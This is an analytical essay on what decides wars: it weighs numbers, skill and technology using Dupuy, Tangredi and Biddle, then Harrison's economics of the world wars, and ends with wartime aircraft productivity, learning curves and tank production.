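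Dupuy uses such values to argue that the quality of people matters more than technology. He calculates that during one eight-day German advance at Kursk, 100 German soldiers were worth 240 Soviet soldiers with comparable equipment. He considers the two sides' technology nearly equal, and the Soviets had a slight advantage in the air for most of the offensive. The German value against the Western Allies averaged about 1.2 from 1943 to 1945, and Allied air support made little difference to it. Dupuy also cites Rafael Eytan, the Israeli chief of staff, who said of Israel's 1982 victory over Syria that if the armies had exchanged weapons, "the result would have been absolutely the same."

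Numbers still matter. Dupuy writes that the Germans lost at Kursk only because Soviet numbers overwhelmed them, and that numbers rather than technology also beat them in the west.

Dupuy's case against technology is weaker than his case for skill, because the value includes whatever the theoretical ratio omits or misjudges, such as luck, supply and surprise. Dupuy holds that the T-34 was better than any German tank at Kursk, while the Hoover Institution's account gives the advantage, at least on paper, to the Panther and the Tiger. If the Hoover Institution is right and Dupuy's weapon scores reflect his own view, some of the 2.4 belongs to German engineering. His Arab-Israeli cases support his argument in part, but they also show a large effect from technology. Israel controlled the air in 1967 and won easily, but in 1973 Soviet-made air defenses protected the Arab armies, which fought much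 better. Dupuy himself infers that air power had mattered more in 1967 than anyone had realized.

The more serious problem is that Dupuy derives the value from the result. Lee's army gets a high value because it did better than expected, and that value is then used to explain why it did better. The reasoning would not be circular if the value from one battle predicted the result of the next. The German record offers some evidence that it does, since Dupuy found a similar advantage in engagement after engagement over more than a year, which would be surprising if he were measuring only luck.

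### Twenty-eight naval wars

At sea, the record seems to favor numbers much more clearly. Tangredi (2023), in *Bigger Fleets Win*, reports that the larger fleet won 25 of the 28 wars he studied with significant naval combat. These wars range from the Greco-Persian Wars of about 500 BC to the proxy conflicts of the Cold War, according to Lendon (2023) in *Expert's warning to US Navy on China*. A smaller fleet with better technology won the other three: the Byzantines against Arabs, Vikings and others until about the year 1000, the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean from 1500 to 1580, and the British and other Europeans against China between about 1840 and 1900. Tangredi, a retired US Navy captain, was arguing against letting the American fleet shrink while China's grows.

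He counted a side as the winner if it achieved its strategic objectives, and he included a war if historians agree that naval operations contributed significantly to the outcome. This affects what the count means, because a side can be counted as a naval winner when its army contributed much to the victory, and a country that can afford the larger fleet can often afford the larger army too.

The figure of 25 must also include wars between roughly equal fleets. Tangredi writes that better strategy and better-trained crews decided those wars, but he can't have counted them separately, because 25 and 3 already add up to 28. A clearly larger fleet must therefore have won fewer than 25 of the wars.

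Which side has more ships can depend on when they are counted. The Second World War is good evidence for the value of shipyards, but not of starting with more ships. Japan and the United States each entered the war with eight aircraft carriers, and the American ones were divided between two oceans. By Tangredi's count, Japan built 18 more during the war and the United States built 144. The United States had the larger fleet by the end because it had much greater industrial capacity.

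Tangredi sets a stricter standard for technology than for numbers. He counts a side as technologically superior only if some technical capability decided at least one major engagement in its favor. A fleet with better ships that lost every battle would not qualify, so the definition already depends on results. His example of the Napoleonic wars shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. The French built better ships, but the British had more ships, better-trained crews and Nelson. Tangredi points out that a large fleet makes training easier and often means that the government takes strategy seriously. In such cases numbers and skill rise together, and counting wars attributes the whole effect to numbers.

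### Biddle on force employment

Dupuy's value measures how much better one army fought, but not what it did differently. In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle looks for that difference in force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which a force uses its people and weapons.

Biddle's theory begins with firepower. By the First World War, artillery and machine guns could destroy almost any number of men crossing open ground in enemy view, so sending more men mostly added casualties. Late in that war, armies found a solution that Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers disperse and move in small groups from cover to cover, while other troops and artillery fire at the defenders to keep them from shooting back. Infantry, tanks and artillery work as combined arms, each dealing with threats that would stop the others. Defenders also hide and disperse. They hold positions in depth, one behind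 another, so that an attacker who breaks through the first still faces the rest while reserves arrive.

How much numbers and technology matter therefore depends on whether an army can do all this. An army that can't will lose its men before their numbers make a difference, and it will suffer more with every improvement in the enemy's weapons. When both armies can, better weapons matter much less because they have few exposed targets to hit. In Lanchester's terms, cover turns aimed fire into unaimed fire, so the square law, which assumes aimed fire, no longer applies. The long-term record is consistent with this. Yigit found that soldiers spread out more as weapons became deadlier, and that daily casualty rates fell over four centuries.

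Biddle tests the theory on cases where numbers and technology would suggest a different result. In Operation Michael, in March 1918, the Germans attacked the British with few tanks and much the same weapons that had produced years of stalemate. They used the new methods against a defense with too many men near the front, and advanced as far as forty miles. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. They sent massed armor across open ground into a deep defense, and stopped after about seven miles. Biddle also examines the 1991 Gulf War, runs statistical tests on larger sets of battles, and experiments with a combat simulation.

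The two battles are good evidence that force employment can outweigh the other factors. They are weaker evidence that it usually does, because Biddle chose battles that rival theories had trouble explaining. Judging how well an army used cover and reserves also requires a detailed history of each battle, and knowing who won may bias the historian's judgment.

*Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) applied Biddle's mathematical model to the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008 and found that the model did not match the outcome. The paper suggested that morale and unit cohesion may have to be part of the explanation. According to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle himself called the record of predictions based on force employment "poor" and considered none of the rival approaches proven either.

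The theory covers only medium- and high-intensity land warfare, so it does not conflict with Tangredi's count. If cover keeps a numerical advantage from compounding on land, numbers should matter more at sea, where a surface fleet has no hills or buildings to hide behind.

### Commanders choose their battles

All of these studies use battles that somebody chose to fight, with forces somebody chose to send. Suppose that armies differ in quality, and that generals fight only when they expect an even chance of winning. An army whose soldiers were half as good would then fight only when it had enough extra men to compensate. Each side would have an even chance in every recorded battle, and an analyst would find no connection between numbers and victory, even though doubling either army would have decided any of the battles.

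Real commanders do something like this. Dupuy notes that in the October War of 1973, Israel divided its troops between the Egyptian and Syrian fronts roughly in line with his effectiveness values, and both fronts ended in a virtual stalemate. He takes this as confirmation of the values. It also means that the troop numbers on those two fronts, taken alone, show very little about how much numbers matter.

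On land, battle records tend to understate the effect of numbers because the side with worse troops brings more of them. At sea, the records tend to overstate it if Tangredi is right that large fleets also train better.

Selection could also explain the odd success of the logarithmic law. At Kursk the two armies' daily numbers rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.6, partly because each side sent troops where it expected trouble. If an army's size rises and falls with the enemy's, its losses may seem to depend on its own size when the enemy's size is the real cause. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the law's success, because on days when the Soviets had relatively more men, they also suffered relatively heavier losses, the reverse of what the square law predicts. But the Soviets might also have produced that pattern by sending extra men where they were losing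 the most.

Training exercises avoid part of the problem, because the organizers largely decide how many troops take part. Johnson analyzed mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center in the California desert, where electronic devices record who has hit whom and the open terrain suits aimed fire. The square law should have done well there, but Johnson found that a law in which each side's losses depend on its own numbers fit the results better. He suspects that the square law fails because it leaves out suppression. Soldiers under fire take cover and stop shooting, so a larger force does not deliver all the extra fire the equations assume.

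## How larger economies became larger armed forces in the two world wars

In both world wars the side with the larger economies supplied more soldiers and more of most weapons, and it won. The economic historian Mark Harrison argues in *Why the Rich Won* (2004) that a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year, limits how much it can spend on war, and that its GDP per head largely determines what share of GDP it can divert from civilian use. In his account, total GDP and GDP per head together determine how many soldiers and weapons reach the front, and if the war lasts long enough, the side with more of them wins.

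The evidence that larger economies produced larger armed forces is stronger than the evidence that larger forces led to victory. Harrison can compare mobilization across dozens of national cases, but there were only two world wars, and several of the same countries won both.

### From GDP to weapons

For the Second World War, Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compares the great powers by the sides they were on in 1942. Before the war, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union together produced 2.4 times as much as Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, after Germany had gained control of the French economy. By 1944 it was 3.1, because American GDP had almost doubled since 1938 and Italy had left the Axis. (The published text gives 3.3, but Harrison later corrected an error in the Soviet figures.)

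The prewar ratio overstates the Allies' initial advantage because it includes the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which was in the war when it began. Britain and France alone had 0.7 times the GDP of the Axis powers. Counting colonies on both sides raises the figure to 1.4, but colonial income was of little use for war. In 1913 Britain's colonies, excluding the self-governing dominions, had eight times Britain's population but about the same total income. Most of that income went to keeping the colonial population alive, and the rest was hard to tax and far from the fighting.

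The size of a country's armed forces also depended on the share of GDP that its government spent on the war. Multiplying GDP by this share gives a rough measure of the country's total war effort. GDP figures are in billions of dollars at 1990 prices.

| Power, 1943 | GDP | Military share | Military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,399 | 43% | 602 |
| Britain | 361 | 55% | 199 |
| Soviet Union | 305 | 61% | 186 |
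| Germany | 426 | 70% | 298 |
| Japan | 194 | 43% | 83 |
| Italy | 137 | 21% | 29 |

The three Allies come to about 987 and the Axis to 410, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Germany devoted a much larger share of its economy to the war than the United States did, but still spent half as much. Harrison points out that Italy's low share made little difference because its economy was small. The share mattered most on the eastern front, where the German and Soviet economies had been about the same size before the war.

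Harrison's totals for weapons and soldiers show what this spending bought. The table gives the Allied figure divided by the enemy's in each war.

| | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Rifles | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Artillery guns | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Machine guns | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Aircraft | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Armored vehicles | 89 | 4.3 |
| Major warships | – | 5.2 |

The Second World War figures for soldiers are in combatant-years (one person in uniform for one year of war), and those for aircraft cover only combat aircraft. The Allies' advantage was much greater in equipment than in people. They had only 1.4 times as many combatant-years as the Axis, but for each combatant-year they built nearly twice as many combat aircraft and three times as many armored vehicles. The Axis would have had to destroy more than four armored vehicles for each one it lost to wear down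 the Allied tank forces. The warship ratio is less reliable, because the German count includes only submarines.

Germany and Austria-Hungary, the main Central Powers of the First World War, lost even though they made about 82,000 guns to the Allies' 60,000. Their economies produced 20 to 25% less than in peacetime for much of the war, and they ran short of food long before they ran short of guns and shells. The Allies also had a large lead in machine guns, aircraft and tanks.

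### Why richer countries could mobilize more

A country where most people farm just to feed themselves cannot spare many of them for the army or for arms factories. A richer country needs fewer workers to produce food and clothing, and its government is usually better at taxing and keeping records. Harrison tests the effect of wealth on fourteen national cases from the two wars. He measures how far each government raised the share of GDP it spent, or the share it spent on the military, in the first full year of fighting. His best equation is approximately

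rise in share = constant + 0.28 × ln(GDP per head) − 0.18 (if an ocean away) + 0.32 (if the Soviet Union).

By this equation, a country with twice the GDP per head shifted about 19 percentage points more of its GDP to the war in a single year. The equation accounts for more than four fifths of the variation between countries. Similar equations account for about three quarters of the variation in the share of people who served in the armed forces.

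The equation fits well partly because its last term applies only to the Soviet Union, so the equation matches that country exactly, whatever the reason for the Soviet result. Without that term, a similar equation explains only 43% of the variation, and the effect of GDP per head is no longer statistically significant. Harrison's thesis therefore needs a separate explanation for the Soviet Union.

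The effect of wealth is also hard to separate from that of distance from the fighting. During the wars, output generally rose in rich countries and fell in poor ones, and GDP per head accounts for about three fifths of the variation. But the United States, Canada and Australia were both rich and far from the fighting, and once Harrison allows for distance, the effect of wealth on output disappears. He also leaves out Italy in the First World War. The best available estimates show its GDP rising by at least a third, which he thinks is probably wrong. Britain is better evidence for the thesis, because it was rich and within reach of German bombers, and its output still rose by 27% between 1938 and 1943.

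### How large, poor countries broke down

Tsarist Russia's huge population of small farmers proved a disadvantage in the First World War, while Britain, which imported much of its food, did not starve. Many observers had expected the opposite in 1914, because peasants could feed themselves. *Economics of the World Wars* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2008) explains why they were wrong.

The Russian army took young men and horses from the farms. Factories switched to weapons and uniforms, and stopped making the cloth and metal goods that peasants used to buy with the money from their crops. Peasants then had little reason to sell their food, so they ate it, fed it to their animals or hid it. The government gave the army first claim on the food it could get, and prices in the towns soared. It then tried to save money by fixing a low price for grain, which made peasants even less willing to sell.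 Russia still had enough food for everyone, but the workers who made its weapons could not get it. By 1917 there was revolution in the cities. The British and American governments instead paid farmers more, and the farmers grew more.

Austria-Hungary and then Germany broke down in much the same way, so the three empires collapsed in order from poorest to richest. Germany had modern heavy industry, but it belongs in this group because much of its workforce was still in low-productivity farming.

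China suffered a similar collapse after Japan attacked it in 1937. It had three times the population of the Japanese empire and 1.4 times its GDP, but less than half its GDP per head. Its economy disintegrated, and it avoided complete defeat mainly because it was too large for Japan to occupy. Japan got little out of the parts it did occupy. Germany likewise took much less from the farming regions of eastern Europe than from France, the Netherlands and Norway, where it took between 30 and 40% of the national product. France supplied as much food as the occupied Soviet Union, although Germany had invaded the Soviet Union partly to secure its food.

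### Why the Soviet Union survived

The Soviet Union survived 1942, though by the same reasoning it should have collapsed. Its GDP per head before the war was about 40% of Germany's. Between 1940 and 1942 its total GDP fell by a third, which left the German economy one and a half times as large as the Soviet one. Over those two years the Soviet government moved 44% of national product from civilian to military use, more than any other great power moved in two years. In 1942 the Soviet Union built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns, while Germany built 6,200.

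Harrison's main explanation is control over food. Around 1930 Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms, and the state took its share of the harvest before they got theirs. In the First World War, Russian peasants had fed themselves first and left the army and the towns to compete for the rest. In the Second World War, the army and the war workers ate first and the peasants got what remained. The suffering was enormous, and the Soviet Union was the only warring power to experience mass starvation.

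This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one country that was unusual in other ways too. The Soviet Union had been preparing for a long war since the 1920s, and its military share of national product rose from about 1% in 1928 to 17% in 1940. It had vast territory and was almost self-sufficient. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, also stresses the evacuation of arms factories from the path of the German advance, which local officials sometimes carried out without waiting for Moscow's permission. Even so, the country barely survived. By the end of 1941 arms output had multiplied, but steel, coal, power and transport were in chaos, and the government took another year to restore some balance.

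At their peak, the Soviet Union's armed forces were about as large, relative to its population, as one would expect of a country that poor. Harrison therefore calls the idea of limitless Russian manpower a myth. The Soviet Union differed from other poor countries in how many weapons it gave its soldiers.

### Pooling and Lend-Lease

Some of the Soviet war effort came from abroad. Under the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941, the United States gave its allies weapons, vehicles, raw materials, fuel and food without charge. Harrison estimates how much this aid mattered by comparing all the resources a country used for the war with the part it supplied itself. Both figures are percentages of net national product, a narrower measure than GDP, so they are higher than the shares in the table above.

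| | Used for the war | Supplied at home |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1942 | 75% | 66% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 76% | 58% |
| Britain, 1943 | 57% | 47% |
| Germany, 1943 | 76% | 60% |

Imports thus covered about an eighth of the Soviet war effort in 1942 and almost a quarter in 1943. Most Lend-Lease aid arrived after the Soviet Union had survived the worst of the crisis, so it cannot be the main reason the country survived. But the 1942 imports may have mattered a great deal to an economy so close to collapse. Germany also drew heavily on foreign resources, but took them from the countries it had conquered.

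Lend-Lease also inflates the earlier Allied total, because both the giver and the receiver counted the same goods as military spending. American aid came to roughly 5% of American GDP. Counting it only once lowers the Allied advantage in military spending from 2.4 to about 2.2.

On the other hand, pooling made the remaining resources more useful. American industry could equip Soviet and British soldiers who were already close to the enemy. Britain could stop making goods for export and move the workers into war production. It also saved shipping space by importing steel instead of iron ore, and meat and cheese instead of animal feed, according to David Edgerton's chapter in *The Economics of the Second World War* (ed. Broadberry and Harrison, 2020). Edgerton argues that dependence on overseas supply was a strength because it released British workers from farming.

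The Allies had done something similar in the First World War through loans. American credit supported Britain, France and Italy, while Britain and France lent to Italy and Russia. The loans helped France through a late fall in output but did not keep Russia in the war. The German-led alliance shared much less in both wars.

In a toast at the 1943 Teheran conference, Stalin said that without American machines "we would lose this war", according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. A toast to an ally is weak evidence, but the import figures for that year give the claim some support.

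### The condition of time

The Allies' larger economies would not have mattered if Germany's opening offensives had succeeded. In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France quickly and came close before the French and British stopped it at the Marne in September. In the Second World War, Germany's quick campaigns worked until the spring of 1941, and the fall of France removed a great power from the Allied side in weeks. Harrison puts the turning point at the battle of Moscow in late 1941, when Germany failed to knock out the Soviet Union. From then on, both sides were fighting a war of attrition.

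Harrison's GDP series and munitions estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the US War Production Board, show how long the conversion took. The table divides the Allied figure by the Axis figure, using the 1942 alliances throughout. The munitions column adds Canada and leaves out France and Italy.

| Year | GDP | Munitions output |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 (munitions: 1935–39) | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
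| 1941 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Between 1940 and 1942 the GDP ratio hardly changed, but the munitions ratio rose from 1.4 to 3.6. The Allies already had the larger economies and needed about two years to turn them into weapons. Germany had started early, making as many munitions from 1935 to 1939 as all its future opponents together. The 1940 munitions ratio overstates what Germany faced at the time, because it includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not yet in the war. Britain and Canada made $3.5 billion worth of munitions that year, while Germany made $6 billion worth.

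The oceans gave the United States the most time to mobilize, and it did so slowly. Gropman describes American soldiers in 1939 and 1940 training with broomsticks in place of rifles and trucks in place of tanks. The government set up its first mobilization agency in August 1939 and did not create the final one until May 1943. Yet at its peak, American munitions output nearly equaled that of all the other belligerents combined.

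A rich country could also survive bad planning. In 1917 a German minister complained that the army's construction program had used up coal and iron to build munitions factories that now stood idle for lack of coal and workers. In March 1942 American officers warned of plants idle for lack of materials and tanks without guns. Such waste sped up an economic decline already under way in Germany but had little effect on the United States.

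Harrison attributes the end of the Axis advance largely to military failures and to an unexpected will to resist in London, Moscow and Washington. Economics does not explain why these first offensives failed, so GDP can predict who wins a long war but not whether a war will be long.

The historian Niall Ferguson argues that the Allies in the First World War were so much larger that they should have won quickly, and concludes that they squandered their advantage. Broadberry and Harrison partly agree, but say that size alone overstates the advantage. While Russia was in the alliance, GDP per head in the main Allied powers was only 0.8 times that of Germany and Austria-Hungary. It rose to 1.6 times once the United States had taken Russia's place, and the war ended about a year later.

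### Leadership, organization and morale

Richard Overy, a historian of the Second World War, objects that an account based on output leaves no room for moral, political, technical and organizational factors. Germany is his best example. In his chapter of the 2020 collection, he notes that Britain made more of almost every major class of weapon than Germany between 1939 and 1942, although Germany had the larger economy and more steel, coal and workers. He blames poor planning, interference by the armed forces and resistance to mass production. For those three years, organization affected output more than the size of the economy did.

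Harrison does not deny that such factors mattered, but argues that in the two world wars they were often nearly equal on both sides, or became so with time. Defeat usually made armies and governments try harder, and commanders learned from their setbacks. He counts only three collapses of morale in a major army: the Russian in 1917, the French in 1940 and the Italian in 1941. German and Japanese soldiers kept fighting through years of defeat. A well-supplied army could recover from poor morale, but even determined soldiers eventually had to give way without food or ammunition.

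This is persuasive about morale but less so about skill. Dupuy estimated that German troops still had an advantage of about 20% over the Western Allies late in the war, though his figures may not be reliable. Harrison himself writes that British and American troops often lost when they met the Axis on equal terms. By his estimates for 1942 to 1944, the Western Allies made at least three times as many of each major land and air weapon as the forces facing them, and the Soviet Union at least twice as many. He suggests that the Red Army needed a smaller margin because it fought better. Differences in skill therefore persisted and affected how large a material advantage the Allies needed, but the Allies could produce enough weapons to have a very large one.

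### Where the equipment was lost

Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy, accepts that material decided the war but disputes where. Most histories concentrate on land battles such as Stalingrad and Kursk. In his chapter of the collection, O'Brien notes that German ground forces received only about a third of German munitions output. In July 1944, when that output peaked, aircraft made up 48% of it and tanks and other armored vehicles 8%. The United States, Britain and Japan each put at least 70% of their munitions output into the war at sea and in the air.

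He adds that even the great land battles destroyed little equipment compared with what factories were making. He puts German armor losses at Kursk at about 0.2% of annual output. This must mean the output of all munitions, since 0.2% of the armored vehicles Germany built in 1943 would be about twenty. The much higher count of 1,612 German vehicles at Kursk includes those damaged but not destroyed.

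O'Brien argues that the Allies destroyed much more Axis equipment before it reached a battlefield than on one. They prevented some weapons from being built by sinking the ships that carried raw materials to Japan and by bombing German transport. Bombing also hit factories directly, and German aircraft production in the second half of 1943 was about 10% below plan. Many finished aircraft then crashed on the way to the front, because fuel shortages had cut pilot training and rushed production had left faults in the machines. From 1943 the Axis lost as many aircraft in these crashes as in combat. Germany also had to keep most of its fighters at home to defend against Allied bombers, which left its armies with little air cover.

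This changes how much credit each ally deserves more than it changes Harrison's argument, since only rich countries could build fleets and bombers on that scale. But it calls into question his assumption, used to compare production on the eastern front, that two thirds of Germany's land and air weapons went there. If most German fighters were elsewhere, that share is too high, and the Soviet Union had a greater advantage in the air than his figures suggest.

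O'Brien's measure also has a weakness, because a weapon's cost is not the same as its effect on the war. An aircraft costs far more than an infantryman's equipment, but Germany also needed infantry to hold its front, and most of the German soldiers who died were killed in the east. The air and sea war made Germany's defeats there much more likely, but the land battles still had to be fought.

### Beyond the world wars

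Broadberry and Harrison warn against applying the pattern to other periods. At the peak of the world wars, the main powers devoted more than half of their national income to the war effort. Before 1914 most people were too poor, and most governments too inefficient, for that to be possible. After 1945 nuclear weapons let even a small rich country or a large poor one acquire enormous destructive power for a few billion dollars.

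More recent conflicts offer a cleaner test of whether money helps countries win wars. A link between GDP and victory could be misleading, because a competent government may be good at both economic policy and war. Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025), in *Who Wins Wars?*, avoid this problem by using changes in world commodity prices, which can enrich a country regardless of how well it is governed. Libya, for example, did well against Chad when oil prices were high around 1980, but lost to it in 1987 after prices had fallen.

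Across more than 700 disputes between 1977 and 2013, a windfall worth 10% of GDP relative to the opponent raised a country's chance of winning instead of drawing by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of the windfall went to the military, so each extra dollar of military spending probably had a much larger effect than each dollar of the windfall. But only 1.4% of the disputes were full-scale wars. Most were threats, seizures or clashes that ended long before either side had to mobilize its economy.

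## How wartime factories traded better designs for higher output

The Allies needed two years to gain their lead in weapons, and they spent much of that time building factories and working out how to run them. In 1937 American firms made about 3,100 aircraft, mostly small private planes. In 1944 they made close to 100,000, many of them heavy bombers. They increased output partly by hiring more people and partly by changing how they worked. The new methods were only worthwhile if a design stayed the same for a long time, but armed forces at war always have reasons to want a better weapon.

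### Setting up a production line

Before the war, skilled men built each aircraft to the customer's order and adjusted the parts until they fit. Drawings often left out measurements because the foremen knew them.

To raise output, the United States first needed plants. Car makers and appliance firms switched to making engines and propellers, but they needed new equipment to do it. Ford's existing tools covered only about a tenth of what it needed to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines. The government paid for most of the new aircraft plants. In *Learning by Necessity*, a study of American aircraft plants, Ilzetzki (2024) found that the floor space in use followed spending on buildings by about nine months.

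The next job was to make parts interchangeable, so that any wing panel would fit any aircraft of that model. This required complete drawings with exact tolerances. For the B-24 bomber, Ford started with about 7,500 drawings, which covered only four fifths of the aircraft and were inconsistent in places. It replaced them with more than 20,000.

Managers could then divide the work. North American's plant in Kansas City split the B-25 bomber into five main sections, and each section into smaller assemblies. More people could work on one aircraft at once, and a newcomer had to learn only one small job. At Boeing's Seattle plant, managers closed the central store for finished parts and kept eight to ten days' supply in small bins. Output per hour there rose by 240% between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, although many skilled craftsmen had left the shop floor and their replacements seldom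 stayed long.

Once parts were interchangeable, other firms could make them. For the median airframe plant, the share of work hours done by outside "feeder" plants rose from about 10% to 30% after Pearl Harbor. Feeder plants could hire in small towns that still had spare workers, but managers found their deliveries harder to schedule.

All of this made design changes expensive, since a new part might need new drawings, new tools and a different flow of materials. Yet the P-47 fighter went through five major revisions, which gave it more armor, power and range. The American compromise was the modification center, a separate site where workers installed the latest changes and any special equipment while the factory kept building a standard model. A part that took minutes to fit on the line could take hundreds of hours to fit in a finished aircraft, and the centers used between a quarter and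 half of all the labor that went into American military aircraft. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. The air forces accepted this inefficiency because it let the production line keep running.

### Wright's learning curve

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published a simple rule for how much a factory gains from a long run of one design. Each time the total number built doubles, the labor needed per aircraft falls by the same percentage. If H(n) is the number of hours needed for the nth aircraft,

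H(n) = H(1) × n^(−b), with b = −log₂(r),

where r is the fraction of the hours that remains after each doubling. (Wright applied the rule to the average for all aircraft built so far, but later studies often apply it to the latest one, as here.) On an 80% curve, r is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the later ones take:

| Aircraft | Hours |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 80,000 |
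| 4th | 64,000 |
| 10th | 47,700 |
| 100th | 22,700 |
| 1,000th | 10,800 |
| 10,000th | 5,200 |

An 80% curve is realistic for the period. Ilzetzki cites an estimate of b = 0.32 for American wartime aircraft, ships and trucks combined.

Most of the labor savings come early in a production run, and a new design pushes the hours per aircraft back up toward their starting level. In this example, building 1,000 aircraft of one model takes about 16 million hours, while building 100 each of ten models takes about 33 million. A country with a fixed workforce would therefore get roughly half as many aircraft by spreading its work across ten models. Under the square law, each of those aircraft would have to be about four times as effective to make up for the smaller number.

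The example exaggerates the penalty because it assumes that nothing a factory learns from one model helps with the next. *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard's study of a commercial aircraft maker, found that some but not all of a firm's experience carries over to a new model. Experience also fades with time, so a plant that stops making a model is less efficient when it restarts.

### Did orders make plants more efficient?

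Plants with more experience needed fewer hours, but a learning curve does not show that experience was the reason, since the government may have sent its orders to plants that were already doing well. Ilzetzki found that this was happening, as the production lines that had built the most aircraft had already been more productive a year earlier.

He used the monthly reports that manufacturers had to file with the Army Air Forces, which covered 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. The reports listed each plant's floor space, its shifts, and the labor hours in the last aircraft delivered each month, including hours worked at feeder plants. To separate cause from effect, he looked for changes in orders that came from military strategy and had nothing to do with how well a plant was performing. For example, 60 of the 376 bombers in an August 1943 raid on Schweinfurt were lost beyond the range of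 their fighter escort, and the idea that bombers needed escorts became firmly established. That raised demand for fighters, whether or not a given fighter plant was improving.

Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. That output is his instrument, a variable that should affect a plant's productivity only through its orders. The instrument could be invalid if, for example, fighter makers were all improving together for some technical reason, but the results were similar when he controlled for productivity growth on other lines making the same type.

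In Ilzetzki's published study, 1% more demand raised the number of aircraft produced per hour worked by about 0.5% twelve months later. Total factor productivity, which compares output with labor and capital together, rose by about the same amount. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.25% to 0.75%. Without the instrument, the same equation gives almost no effect. That is odd if officials favored the most productive plants, which should have made the simple correlation too high. Ilzetzki suggests that officials also steered orders to areas with spare workers, where plants may have been less productive.

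The effect was nearly twice as large in plants that had been using their machines most heavily early in the war, at about 0.52% against 0.28% in the others. Ilzetzki attributes this to the cost of running near full capacity. A plant with idle machines can fill a new order by adding a shift, but one that is already stretched has to pay overtime, usually at one and a half times the normal wage, and wears out its equipment. New methods take money and effort to introduce, so they are more worthwhile for the stretched plant. The busier plants also sent more work to feeder plants when demand rose, while the others did not.

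The busy plants were also about six years older on average. Allowing for age did not shrink the gap, but it made the estimate much less reliable. The busy plants responded more strongly to each extra order, but they did not improve more overall between 1943 and 1945.

These hours exclude work at modification centers, so the factory figures understate the labor in a combat-ready aircraft. The productivity growth still seems real. At the few centers that served a single plant, employment did not grow faster when the plant became more efficient, which suggests that the plant was not simply leaving more work for the center to finish.

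### Why overall productivity could fall

Alexander Field reached the opposite conclusion for American manufacturing as a whole. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he estimates that total factor productivity fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, or about a tenth over the three years.

Ilzetzki's and Field's findings can both be right because they compare different things. Suppose a factory makes civilian goods worth $10 for each hour of work. It switches to bombers and at first produces only $4 worth an hour, then learns to produce $8 worth. Productivity in making bombers has doubled, but the factory is still a fifth less productive than it was in peacetime. Ilzetzki compares each aircraft model only with itself at the same plant, so he leaves out the loss from switching, which Field includes.

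The loss of productivity could also recur during the war. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) gives the example of a plant that retools from the B-24 to the larger B-29. The hours per aircraft fall throughout each run but jump at the changeover, so they may be no lower at the end than at the beginning. Manufacturers also faced shortages, hoarded materials and had to stop and start production. Japan's conquests had cut off almost all natural rubber by April 1942, and *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* counts this as another cause of the decline in productivity.

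I find the explanation convincing, but the 3.7% figure is less certain. In 1944 about 40% of manufacturing output was munitions, which had no market price. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, dollar figures measure bomber output correctly, but if it was worth only two, a third of the apparent output was inflation. Field had to choose a price index and used one for consumer goods. An official index for defense purchases, compiled decades later, shows munitions prices falling, which would make wartime productivity look better. He is more confident in his estimate of a 1.4% annual decline from 1941 to 1948, because production in both years was mostly civilian.

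The United States wanted bombers more than cars and accepted some loss of efficiency to get them, so a fall in productivity did not mean that mobilization had failed. Most of the growth in aircraft output came from added resources. From the beginning of 1942 to the peak of production, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold while the number of aircraft produced grew 3.5-fold, so output per unit of input rose by only about 40%. Measured by weight, output per unit of input rose much more, because the aircraft were getting larger.

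### Four tanks

Countries building tanks faced the same choice between output and design. The Soviet Union and the United States each settled on one medium tank and built it in huge numbers. Germany introduced the heavy Tiger in 1942 and, in 1943, the Panther, a medium tank with a better gun and thicker front armor than its rivals.

| Tank | Number built in the war | Price |
|---|---|---|
| T-34 | more than 50,000 | 269,500 rubles in 1941, 135,000 in 1943 |
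| Sherman | about 49,000 | about $45,000 to $64,000 |
| Panther | about 6,000 | about 117,000 marks |
| Tiger I | about 1,350 | about 251,000 marks |

The German prices exclude the gun and radio. Wartime prices in different currencies are hard to compare, but at the prewar exchange rate of about 2.5 marks to the dollar, a Sherman cost between 110,000 and 160,000 marks, about the same as a Panther.

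Labor hours are even harder to compare. The hours needed to build a T-34 fell from about 8,000 in 1941 to 3,700 in 1943. By then Soviet factories had built roughly fifteen to twenty times as many T-34s as they had by the middle of 1941, so an 80% learning curve would predict a fall to between 3,000 and 3,500. A Tiger supposedly took 300,000 hours, a figure from the illustrated manual for Tiger crews, where it was meant to impress on them how much their tank was worth. At German wages of roughly a mark an hour, that labor alone would have cost more than the whole tank. The figure may include all the work that went into the materials, back to mining the coal, or it may be exaggerated. Estimates for the Sherman and the Panther vary too much to be useful, depending on whether they include the engine, armor and other bought-in parts.

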